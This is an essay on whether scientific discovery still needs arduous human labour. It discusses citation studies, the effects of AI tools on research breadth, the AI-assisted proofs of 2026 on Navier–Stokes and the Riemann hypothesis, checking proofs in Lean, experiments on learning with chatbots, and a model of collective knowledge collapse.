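After losing Google, however, the Chinese economists cited fewer recent papers and more old ones, compared with economists in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Perhaps a search engine mostly helps people find whatever was hardest for them to reach. For an economist in Beijing this was new research from abroad, while for someone with a good university library it may have been the old volumes in the basement.

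It is also unclear whether citing fewer papers is bad. Harnad (2008), in *Are Online and Free Online Access Broadening or Narrowing Research?*, suggested that researchers used to cite whatever they could get hold of, and could be more selective once everything was available. He pointed to astrophysics, where nearly all papers were already free online and reference lists had become slightly shorter. He accepted that some researchers follow the crowd, but thought better selection explained more of what Evans had found. Citation counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a paper that everyone cites may be the best one or may only have appeared first in the search results.

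There is little sign that online search narrowed the literature as a whole, and Drivas's results suggest that later search engines helped ideas spread. Evans may still be right that early online journals had a narrowing effect, if other changes outweighed it.

### AI methods and the range of topics

Eighteen years after his study of online journals, Evans and three colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to judge from a paper's title and abstract whether it used AI. They checked the model's judgements against those of human experts, and it scored 0.875 out of 1 on a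 measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. It identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it could expect to lead a research project, defined as being the last author on a paper, after 7.33 years instead of 8.70.

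To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used a second language model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared the "diameter" of the space covered by samples of AI papers with that covered by samples of other papers. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus narrower fields.

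Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work were 22% less likely to cite one another if that work used AI. They describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular topic without building on each other's results. Their best explanation is that AI needs data. Topics with plenty of data attracted more AI research, while a topic's popularity and funding had almost no relation to how much it attracted. The origins of natural phenomena might then receive less attention, because data on them are often scarce.

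### What the AI figures can support

The career figures are weak evidence that AI made anyone more productive. Hao and colleagues counted anyone who had published an AI paper as an AI scientist, and prolific authors have more chances to publish one. Suppose AI has no effect on productivity and each paper has a 1% chance of using it. Someone with 10 papers then has about a 10% chance of being counted as an AI scientist, and someone with 100 papers has a 63% chance, so the AI scientists will appear far more productive. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which strengthens the evidence, but they acknowledge that they could not fully establish a cause. Researchers who took up computers in the 1950s and 1960s had also been more productive beforehand.

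Hao and colleagues measured narrowing by comparing AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it, so their figure doesn't show whether science as a whole narrowed. Adding AI papers to the literature cannot reduce the range that the other papers cover. The overall range would shrink only if scientists abandoned other topics in order to use AI, and this comparison cannot show whether they did. AI papers were also less than 1% of the total, so a slightly narrower range among them would hardly change the overall range.

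Papers may also look alike only because they share a method. Two abstracts that describe a neural network have something in common even if one is about rocks and the other about tumours. A fairer test would compare AI papers with papers that use another widely applicable technique, such as electron microscopy. A shared method could also explain the lonely crowds, because people who apply one method to different subjects have little reason to cite each other. The papers that cited a given AI paper did cover a slightly wider range of subjects, by 3.46%, than those that cited other papers.

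Other evidence suggests that AI can broaden research. AlphaFold's free predictions led scientists to study a broader range of proteins. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that AI research was more novel and more cited, although this depended on how researchers used AI. Greater novelty is compatible with a narrowing of research overall, since each paper can contain something new while all of them crowd into the same area.

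The difference may be that AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none, while most of the tools in Hao and colleagues' study needed data that others had already collected. Their sample includes many old statistical methods, such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by Gans in which AI fills gaps between known results. When AI has limited power, it makes work in familiar areas easier, so scientists do more of it. They take on more novel work only when AI is sufficiently capable. If Gans is right, a narrowing that accompanied the AI of the 1990s or 2010s may not continue with much stronger systems.

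### Language models and forgotten papers

Hao and colleagues could detect AI use only if a paper's title or abstract revealed it, so they missed scientists who used a chatbot to find papers. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) come closer to capturing this kind of use in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*. They followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields, and compared their publications after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, with the trend from 2011 to 2022.

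The average scientist published in 2.8 fields in 2025, up from 2.3 in 2022 and 15.6% above the earlier trend. In 2025, 35.5% of authors published in a field new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022. By 2025, 37.4% of references came from outside the citing paper's field, 6.1% above the earlier trend. In most major fields, papers became more evenly spread across topics, which is the opposite of what one would expect if language models were leading everyone to the same topics.

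To see whether AI contributed to this, Zheng and colleagues estimated how much of each author's writing resembled a language model's. Authors with more AI-like writing already explored more widely than others before 2023, and the gap then grew. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a mixture of selection and reinforcement, but say they cannot show that AI caused it. Writing style is only a rough guide to how people search, although Zheng and colleagues cite a survey in which scientists who wrote with AI were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely as others to use it for tasks such as finding information.

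The pandemic may explain some of the change. Many biomedical researchers worked on Covid-19 between 2020 and 2022, and research would probably have become more varied as they returned to other topics, even without language models. The study is therefore modest evidence against narrowing, and weaker evidence that language models have widened what scientists read.

An episode in mathematics shows more directly what these models can find. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the announcement. The site described a problem as open if Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5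 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the ten problems.

GPT-5's search was useful even though it proved nothing new, because in each of the ten cases, anyone who trusted the list could have spent months or years proving something already in print. A keyword search can easily miss a published solution, because mathematicians may state the same problem in different words or give the paper a title that doesn't hint at it. A language model can recognise the problem in unfamiliar wording. The ten cases were chosen because the search succeeded, so they don't show how often such searches fail.

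## Famous mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026

GPT-5 had only found other people's solutions to Erdős's problems, but within a year AI systems were finding their own proofs of much better-known statements. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) traces the change to May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Exactly six months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude.

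These results test the labour claim more directly than the ages of prizewinners do. People had worked on the problems for decades without success, and now they could also use AI. Each solution still required choosing the problem, steering the search, finding the argument, checking it and explaining it, and how much human labour remained depends on the task.

### How a computer checks a proof

A conventional proof leaves out steps that readers can fill in, and other mathematicians decide whether it is convincing. A formal proof includes every step, written in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check it.

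Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's users define a number as even if it equals r + r for some whole number r. If a = m + m and b = n + n, then

a + b = (m + n) + (m + n)

so a + b is even too, with m + n in the role of r. In Lean, the author has to supply m + n and justify the rearrangement from rules that Lean already accepts. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms no matter how anyone found it, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. The kernel needs no ingenuity, only time, so it can check a proof that is far too long for anyone to read.

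The kernel does not check whether a statement means what people think it means. If a careless author defined "even" to include every whole number, Lean would accept a proof that 3 is even. People therefore have to read the definitions, which is much less work than reading the proof. An author could also cheat by adding an axiom, or by writing "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean skip a step, but a simple search will find these. Mathematicians can guard against bugs in the kernel by checking the proof with several kernels that different people wrote.

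Writing good definitions takes human effort. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Because they did this before anyone had a proof, nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit one.

### Cheap proofs in August

At the start of August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which, it said, nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. An internal version of its Astra model had found them. The company put the cost of each at less than $2,000, based on the price of an existing model. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that OpenAI did not report how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it had tried 100 problems to solve these ten, each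 solution would really have cost

100 × $2,000 / 10 = $20,000

which is still less than a mathematician's salary for a year.

In the same month, Anthropic announced a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Someone had asked Claude to tackle the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product. Claude is the paper's listed author and is credited with the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, while two of the company's mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Alpöge, studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called it AI's first major advance on the distribution of prime numbers, but judged the Riemann hypothesis no closer to a solution.

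### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure divided by its density, ν its viscosity (a measure of internal friction) and f any outside force per unit of mass. Engineers use the equations to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer, as one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

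Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, laid much of the groundwork. Over several years they developed a method called forcing, which exploits the term f, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. Most experts left this term out because they assumed it made no difference. Rearranging the equation shows why it can help:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

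It is easy to write down a flow that speeds up without limit and calculate the force that would produce it. Usually that force also becomes infinite, so the example proves nothing interesting. The hard part is designing a flow in which the enormous terms on the right side of the equation cancel each other and leave a smooth force.

In 2025 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up the method with Alpöge. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reports that they worked for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex extensively. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved that a smooth force can make a solution of the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity) develop a singularity. Lean confirmed the proof, but the AI models' explanation was barely readable, so Buckmaster and Alpöge began rewriting it step by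 step.

OpenAI then solved the full problem in less than a week. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, so they set a new internal model to work on all the problems that were still open. The model powered many AI agents, which are programs that can use tools and pursue a task without step-by-step instructions. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down.

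The agents also tried easier problems, and nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations can develop a singularity with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Later they used Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. It is a vortex that spirals inward and grows longer and thinner as it speeds up. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

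Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives said the solution had cost "millions of dollars". The agents produced about 300 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write, including 130 billion for Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, so Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. The internal model had no public price, and OpenAI's costs may have been quite different.

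If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. The true figure is lower because OpenAI added agents along the way. An agent's hour is also not equivalent to a person's. But there was still a lot of labour, and machines did it, with thousands of agents working at once.

The staff's share of the work was small by comparison. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), OpenAI's Dan Roberts likened it to a bumblebee carrying information between groups. The work, including the Lean check, was finished by 6 September. If 20 people had worked 16 hours a day for those six days, they would have spent 1,920 hours in total, or about one person's working year.

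### What the rumour was worth

That estimate leaves out any help OpenAI got from Buckmaster and Alpöge's year of work. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI concentrated on forcing after hearing rumours of the pair's method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before the pair released it, and maintains that the proofs differ significantly. It could not entirely rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

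Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour was valuable because it suggested that AI could now solve problems of this kind, and so made a search costing millions of dollars look worthwhile. A researcher who knows that a solution exists can also persist with an approach she might otherwise abandon.

Human work contributed more to the solution than the rumour did. The American Mathematical Society described the machine's contribution as "the final steps" of the solution, according to the news site Stuff. The agents used forcing. Córdoba told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock". Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

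Some experts are also unsatisfied because OpenAI's solution uses an outside force. The official problem allows one, but many mathematicians had in mind a fluid with no outside force, and the method may not extend to that case. Cutts (2026) notes in *OpenAI is turning math into a pay-to-win game* that a week after the announcement, the Clay Institute was still considering whether OpenAI had solved the problem as originally formulated. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

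Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) judged that the proof, if correct, would be the most important AI had found by a significant margin. It remained the most important AI proof for ten weeks.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...

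Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of this number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

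Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 2026. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that one might come with AI's help in 2050, and expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in July forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected a proof in the 2040s. Even specialists seem to be poor judges of how much more work a problem needs.

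Long before he worked with Claude, Alpöge was a student who planned to attempt the problem decades later and tried to learn every tool he might need. By his timeline, the final effort took about six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. He steered Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and then towards the right counterpart in the full problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me".

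The proof builds on a method that the mathematician Stepanov used for a version of the hypothesis about counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Suppose there are N solutions, and a mathematician constructs a nonzero polynomial of degree d that vanishes m times at each of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so

N × m ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m

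If d is 1,000 and m is 10, there can be at most 100 solutions. Raising m without raising d tightens the limit.

Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing several times. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. The length of the chain grows like √X for a sum over primes up to X, so a sum over primes up to a million needs on the order of a thousand lifts.

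Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that its final theorem exactly matched the statement already in Mathlib, and several independent programs checked the proof. Two of these programs have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

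Explaining the proof will take much longer. Alpöge acknowledges that he has not mastered large parts of it. He drafted a prose version with Claude but did not publish it because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. Its 22 November draft still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

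On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a shorter version of the proof. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, and passed every check Rubinstein ran. The proof settles whether the hypothesis is true, though mathematicians may disagree about how much an unreadable proof adds to understanding.

### A proof attempted without AI

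Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil said that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a different proof without AI. Masullo had shared the work with other mathematicians months earlier. Mowshowitz reports that the manuscript is about 940 pages long, and that Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems.

If Masullo's proof is sound, it will show that a person could have solved the problem without AI, given enough time. If it fails, it will be another case in which great effort on the Riemann hypothesis was not enough. Either way, Alpöge and Claude have shown that the hypothesis could be proved without a person first writing anything like those 940 pages.

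Mathematicians will have to check Masullo's argument line by line unless someone translates it into Lean. Computers checked Alpöge's proof in about a day, although its prose draft was more than 260 times as long as Masullo's manuscript.

The race was unfair because Alpöge worked at an AI company and had its models to help him. Two projects are also too few to show how often either approach succeeds.

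### What people still did

The division of labour was similar in the three best-documented cases.

| | Zeta zeros (August) | Navier–Stokes (September) | Riemann hypothesis (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Sumner | OpenAI staff, from the Clay Institute's list | Alpöge, as a student |
| Steering | Sumner | OpenAI staff, for less than a week | Alpöge, for about six weeks |
| Finding the argument | Claude | About 10,000 agents, in 88 hours | Mostly Claude |
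| Checking | Claude and an Anthropic employee, using Lean | GPT-6 Astra, using Lean, in 17 hours | Volunteers, using Lean and other checkers, in about a day |
| Explaining | Claude, with two mathematicians | A 166-page paper | Unfinished |

The labour claim fails in these cases because nobody had to spend years looking for the final argument, and AI did most or all of the work of finding it. Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on the Euler equations took almost a year even with AI, but a newer model settled a closely related question in about 50 hours, which suggests that much of that year was due to the tools they had.

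The claim about training holds up better. Alpöge had prepared for the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, and he recognised which simpler problem to imitate. Mathematicians at OpenAI directed the work on Navier–Stokes. To find out how much their training mattered, someone would have to give the same models to people without that training and compare the results.

OpenAI's experience suggests that steering, or at least the choice of problem, still mattered in September. Its agents attempted all six open Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and solved one, Navier–Stokes. Staff moved agents away from the other five once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so those problems were not fully tested. The models also improved between September and November, so Alpöge's guidance cannot fully explain the later success.

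### The labour that came before

Defenders of arduous effort can reply that people had already done the work. The models learned from centuries of human mathematics, and OpenAI's agents could also consult a stored copy of the internet. The Navier–Stokes proof used forcing, and the Riemann proof draws on Stepanov's method and ideas from across number theory. Its formal version relies on a library that volunteers spent years building. After AI solved one of Erdős's problems earlier in the year, Tao compared it to a clever student who had memorised everything for the test without deeply understanding it (The New York Times, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*).

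This reply is right about the past, but it applies to human mathematicians too. Anyone who proved the Riemann hypothesis by hand would also have needed earlier work, whether Stepanov's method or something else. Earlier generations had to work hard, but this does not show that the next discovery requires another generation of hard work.

The reply would be stronger if models could only recombine existing human writing, because they would run short of material when people stopped adding to it. Tao said in March that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Claude's chain of theta lifts looks like at least a new connection. But Williams cautions that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to know yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

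The cost of a discovery also depends on how past work is counted. The mathematics in old journals would exist whether or not anyone used it for a new proof, so it makes little sense to include its cost in the cost of that proof. Training a model is a more recent expense, and its owner can spread it over many uses. OpenAI released 706 significant results together in October. If a model had cost a hypothetical $1 billion to train and the full amount were divided among those results, each one's share would be about $1.4 million. If the model also had millions of paying users, each result's fair share would be far smaller.

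### Computing and checking

The computing that replaced human labour cost under $2,000 for each of the August problems and millions of dollars for Navier–Stokes. A university department could afford the August proofs but probably not the Navier–Stokes proof. If a mathematician costs $200,000 a year to employ, $6.5 million would pay for about 32 years of work. Mathematicians had collectively spent far longer than that on Navier–Stokes without solving it.

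Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, which helps AI in two ways. Companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and receives feedback on which ones work. The New York Times notes that this suits mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, better than philosophy or creative writing. Easy checking also makes it practical to search through many bad ideas for a good one. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which one is correct. A mathematician who needed a week to check each proof would take about 19 years. A computer that needed an hour for each would take about six weeks, and 1,000 computers would take an hour. Researchers in most other sciences can't check ideas this quickly, because they still have to wait for the results of experiments or clinical trials.

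## Whether understanding and judgement need the labour

Now that a machine can find a proof and a computer can check it, the insight claim is the best remaining defence of arduous effort. Even if people no longer need years of work to get results, they may need that work to understand the results and to learn which questions are worth asking. Understanding and judgement need separate evidence, because someone can follow a finished proof and still not know what to try next.

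### What Thurston wanted from mathematics

The argument from understanding is older than modern AI. *On proof and progress in mathematics* (Thurston, 1994) argues that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand and think more clearly about mathematics, which a count of their theorems doesn't measure. The mathematician William Thurston compared counting theorems to what people do when they first use computers, which is to print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that they didn't really want the printout.

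Thurston set a high standard for understanding. He listed seven ways to think about a derivative, which measures how fast a quantity changes, including as the slope of a curve, an instantaneous speed and the best linear approximation near a point. He remembered working hard to absorb each of them and reconcile it with the others. A student who knows only that x² has the derivative 2x can answer exam questions, but may not notice that a problem about speed is also a problem about slopes.

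Thurston was also defending himself, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised him for a "grand insight" whose proof he never fully published. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they wrote that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about judging other people's needs by his own experience.

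Jaffe and Quinn had called mathematics extremely slow and arduous, which astonished Thurston, who thought it moved very quickly. Within a subfield, he wrote, one expert can often explain the proof of a significant theorem to another in minutes, while the paper takes hours or perhaps days to read. If so, most people who understand a theorem never did the labour of finding its proof. But they can follow the explanation only because they already know the subfield. Thurston's essay therefore gives better support to the claim that understanding needs training than to the claim that it needs the labour of discovery.

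### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They supposed that some map needed a fifth colour, and showed that the smallest such map had to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a finite list. Nobody could do the next step by hand, so they used a computer to show, for each arrangement, that a map containing it could not be the smallest one needing a fifth colour.

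*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts the dispute that followed. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the proof brought an empirical element into mathematics. Other mathematicians produced a simpler computer proof in 1997. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof that a small, general-purpose kernel could check, which left little reason to doubt the theorem.

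Thurston thought that people objected to the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem less out of doubt than because they wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) notes that people are still looking for a proof that explains why four colours suffice. So a correct proof can exist for fifty years without giving people the understanding they want. But more than a century of work by hand before 1976 did not produce an explanation either, and there may be no short one to find.

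### Explaining the Riemann proof

People designed the four-colour proof. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), the computer scientist Hoda Heidari and the philosopher Aydin Mohseni argue that mathematicians accepted it partly because people understood both its strategy and the program that checked the cases. Heidari and Mohseni worry that an AI proof may have no strategy that any person understands. The Riemann proof is a partial example, because Alpöge could describe its main idea but not the whole argument.

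De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can grasp and share, so that a mathematician can in principle check a claim without trusting anyone. The Lean code establishes the theorem whether or not it counts as a proof by this definition, but it doesn't give mathematicians an argument they can grasp and check for themselves.

Mathematicians have quickly worked out the proof's outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into three steps. The first, which contains most of the difficulty, uses number theory, including the long chains of theta lifts, to limit how large certain weighted sums over primes can get. The second uses analysis to show that a zero with a real part above 1/2 would break this limit. The third uses a known symmetry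 of the zeta function to rule out zeros with a real part below 1/2, apart from the well-understood exceptions.

That step still lacks a complete explanation for human readers. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the hypothesis on 2 December, twelve days after Alpöge's release, but did not derive the crucial arithmetic bound. Shorter code is not necessarily clearer. Rubinstein reports that the readable edition of the shortened Lean proof has 300,000 lines, about four times as many as the compact edition. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), Alpöge's unpublished prose version is about 60,000 pages long, and he has admitted that the 250,000 pages he first announced was a joke.

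Many mathematicians want to understand the proof. Three days after the Lean community certified it, three mathematicians proposed an open collaboration to write a human-readable version. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

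Other machine proofs have been easier to understand. By 19 October, human experts had made sense of an AI proof of a weaker statement about the same zeros, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). One mathematician called its implications "staggering".

Fukui calls the gap between a checked proof and a human explanation an "understanding debt", and argues that people must close it because methods spread only through people who understand them. That was true until recently. But if Claude can use the chain of theta lifts on another problem, the method can spread without anyone understanding it. The remaining reasons for people to understand the proof would then be curiosity, or the need to judge and direct what machines do.

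### Learning with a chatbot

The best evidence that effort builds understanding comes from experiments with learners. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. They practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, or with only their usual books and notes. Then they all took an exam without AI.

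Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with the ordinary one did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in the exam. Those who got hints did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. Help therefore harmed learning when it let students skip working out the answer.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI impacts skill formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the AI group scored 17% lower on a later test without AI and did not finish the task significantly faster. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations, so if scores followed a bell curve, about 77% of the developers who learned without AI would have beaten the average AI user. AI users who delegated their work to the AI had the lowest scores, but they chose to delegate, so they may have been less skilled or less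 interested to begin with.

These experiments support the insight claim, but they don't show that learning has to take a long time. The developers who used AI spent about as much time as the others and learned less, so how they used the time mattered more than how much they spent. Both experiments were short, and neither involved people learning to do research. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) concludes that existing measurements are not enough to determine whether AI is eroding skills across a population.

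### Learning which questions are good

Neither experiment had learners choose a question. Much of the evidence on judgement comes from researchers' accounts of their own careers, such as Braverman's argument that mathematicians learned what is worth proving through years of proving things.

Thurston describes how, from his undergraduate years onwards, he built up an intuition for three-dimensional spaces and a repertoire of constructions, examples and proofs. This led him to conjecture that all such spaces have a certain geometric structure. The idea went against the trends of the previous 30 years, and topologists took a while to see why it mattered. Two or three years later, after tremendous effort, he proved it for a large class of spaces.

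His good question came before that proof, so the labour of proving it cannot have led him to the question, though the years of exploring examples may have. A machine could now produce such examples far faster, but nobody has tested whether looking through them would build the same intuition. These accounts also lack a comparison group, since every mathematician of Thurston's generation learned by proving things. *TasteVal* shows, however, that AI models can choose experiments efficiently without a human career, at least when someone else has set the goal.

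### How shared knowledge could collapse

AI could help each person who uses it and still harm a community. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this might happen. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (Stone Center, 2026), a summary from MIT, gives the example of an investor, who must understand shares and bonds as well as her own tolerance for risk.

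She learns about both when she studies, and some of the general knowledge she produces reaches everyone else. She gets no reward for that part, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to study. Then she gets an AI adviser, which tells her what suits her own case. The accuracy of her knowledge about her situation is

Y = Y₀ + λe + τ

where Y₀ is what she would know anyway, e is her effort, λ is how much she learns from each unit of effort, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. Each increase in Y helps less than the one before, so better advice gives her less reason to study. Her own decision improves, but the community gets less new general knowledge.

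General knowledge also goes out of date. From one generation to the next, the community's stock X changes according to

1/X(next) = 1/(X + G) + D

where G is the new general knowledge that people's efforts produce and D measures how fast the world changes. With invented values of 1 for X and 0.25 for D, the community needs G to be 1/3 to keep its stock at 1. If AI halves G, the stock falls to about 0.90. A smaller stock makes studying less rewarding, because in this model knowing your own situation is useless without general knowledge to apply to it. The next generation therefore studies even less, and in the worst case the stock shrinks towards zero.

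Whether this happens depends on how strongly people respond to a smaller reward. Effort costs e^α/α, where α is greater than 1. If a little more effort brings a benefit of B per unit, the investor studies until

e^(α−1) = B, and therefore e = B^(1/(α−1))

A 10% fall in B reduces her effort by 10% when α is 2, and by 41% when α is 1.2. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a community with almost no general knowledge will keep losing it if α is below 1.25 and start to recover if α is above that. If effort is responsive enough, sufficiently accurate AI causes general knowledge to collapse no matter how much people knew at the start.

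Based on the model, the Stone Center suggests a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better ways of pooling human knowledge always help.

The collapse depends on assumptions that critics dispute. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how responsive effort is, and that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against that assumption about AI. In an extension to the model, AI does produce some general knowledge, which prevents a total collapse but not a large loss. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, notes that each generation in the model consists of identical people and never overlaps with the next, which leaves out older people who pass on what they know.

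Researchers also differ from investors because they get jobs and prizes for publishing general knowledge, which gives them a reason to consider its benefit to others. The model better fits Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions for free and public knowledge sharing has fallen by 25%. The danger described in the model is real for science, but its size is unknown.

### Explanations, finished proofs and lost skills

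One reply to these worries is that machines can explain proofs, not only produce them. Eight days after Alpöge released his proof, a Yale researcher published Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), an interactive introduction he had asked Claude Fable 5.2 to make. It starts with a sum that readers can do by hand. Thurston observed that mathematicians explain things much faster in conversation than on paper, partly because they can concentrate on whatever the listener finds difficult. A chatbot can also do this to some extent.

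But Lean does not check explanations. Torres describes research by Bastounis and colleagues showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. So someone could study a machine's written argument carefully and still not know why the checked proof works.

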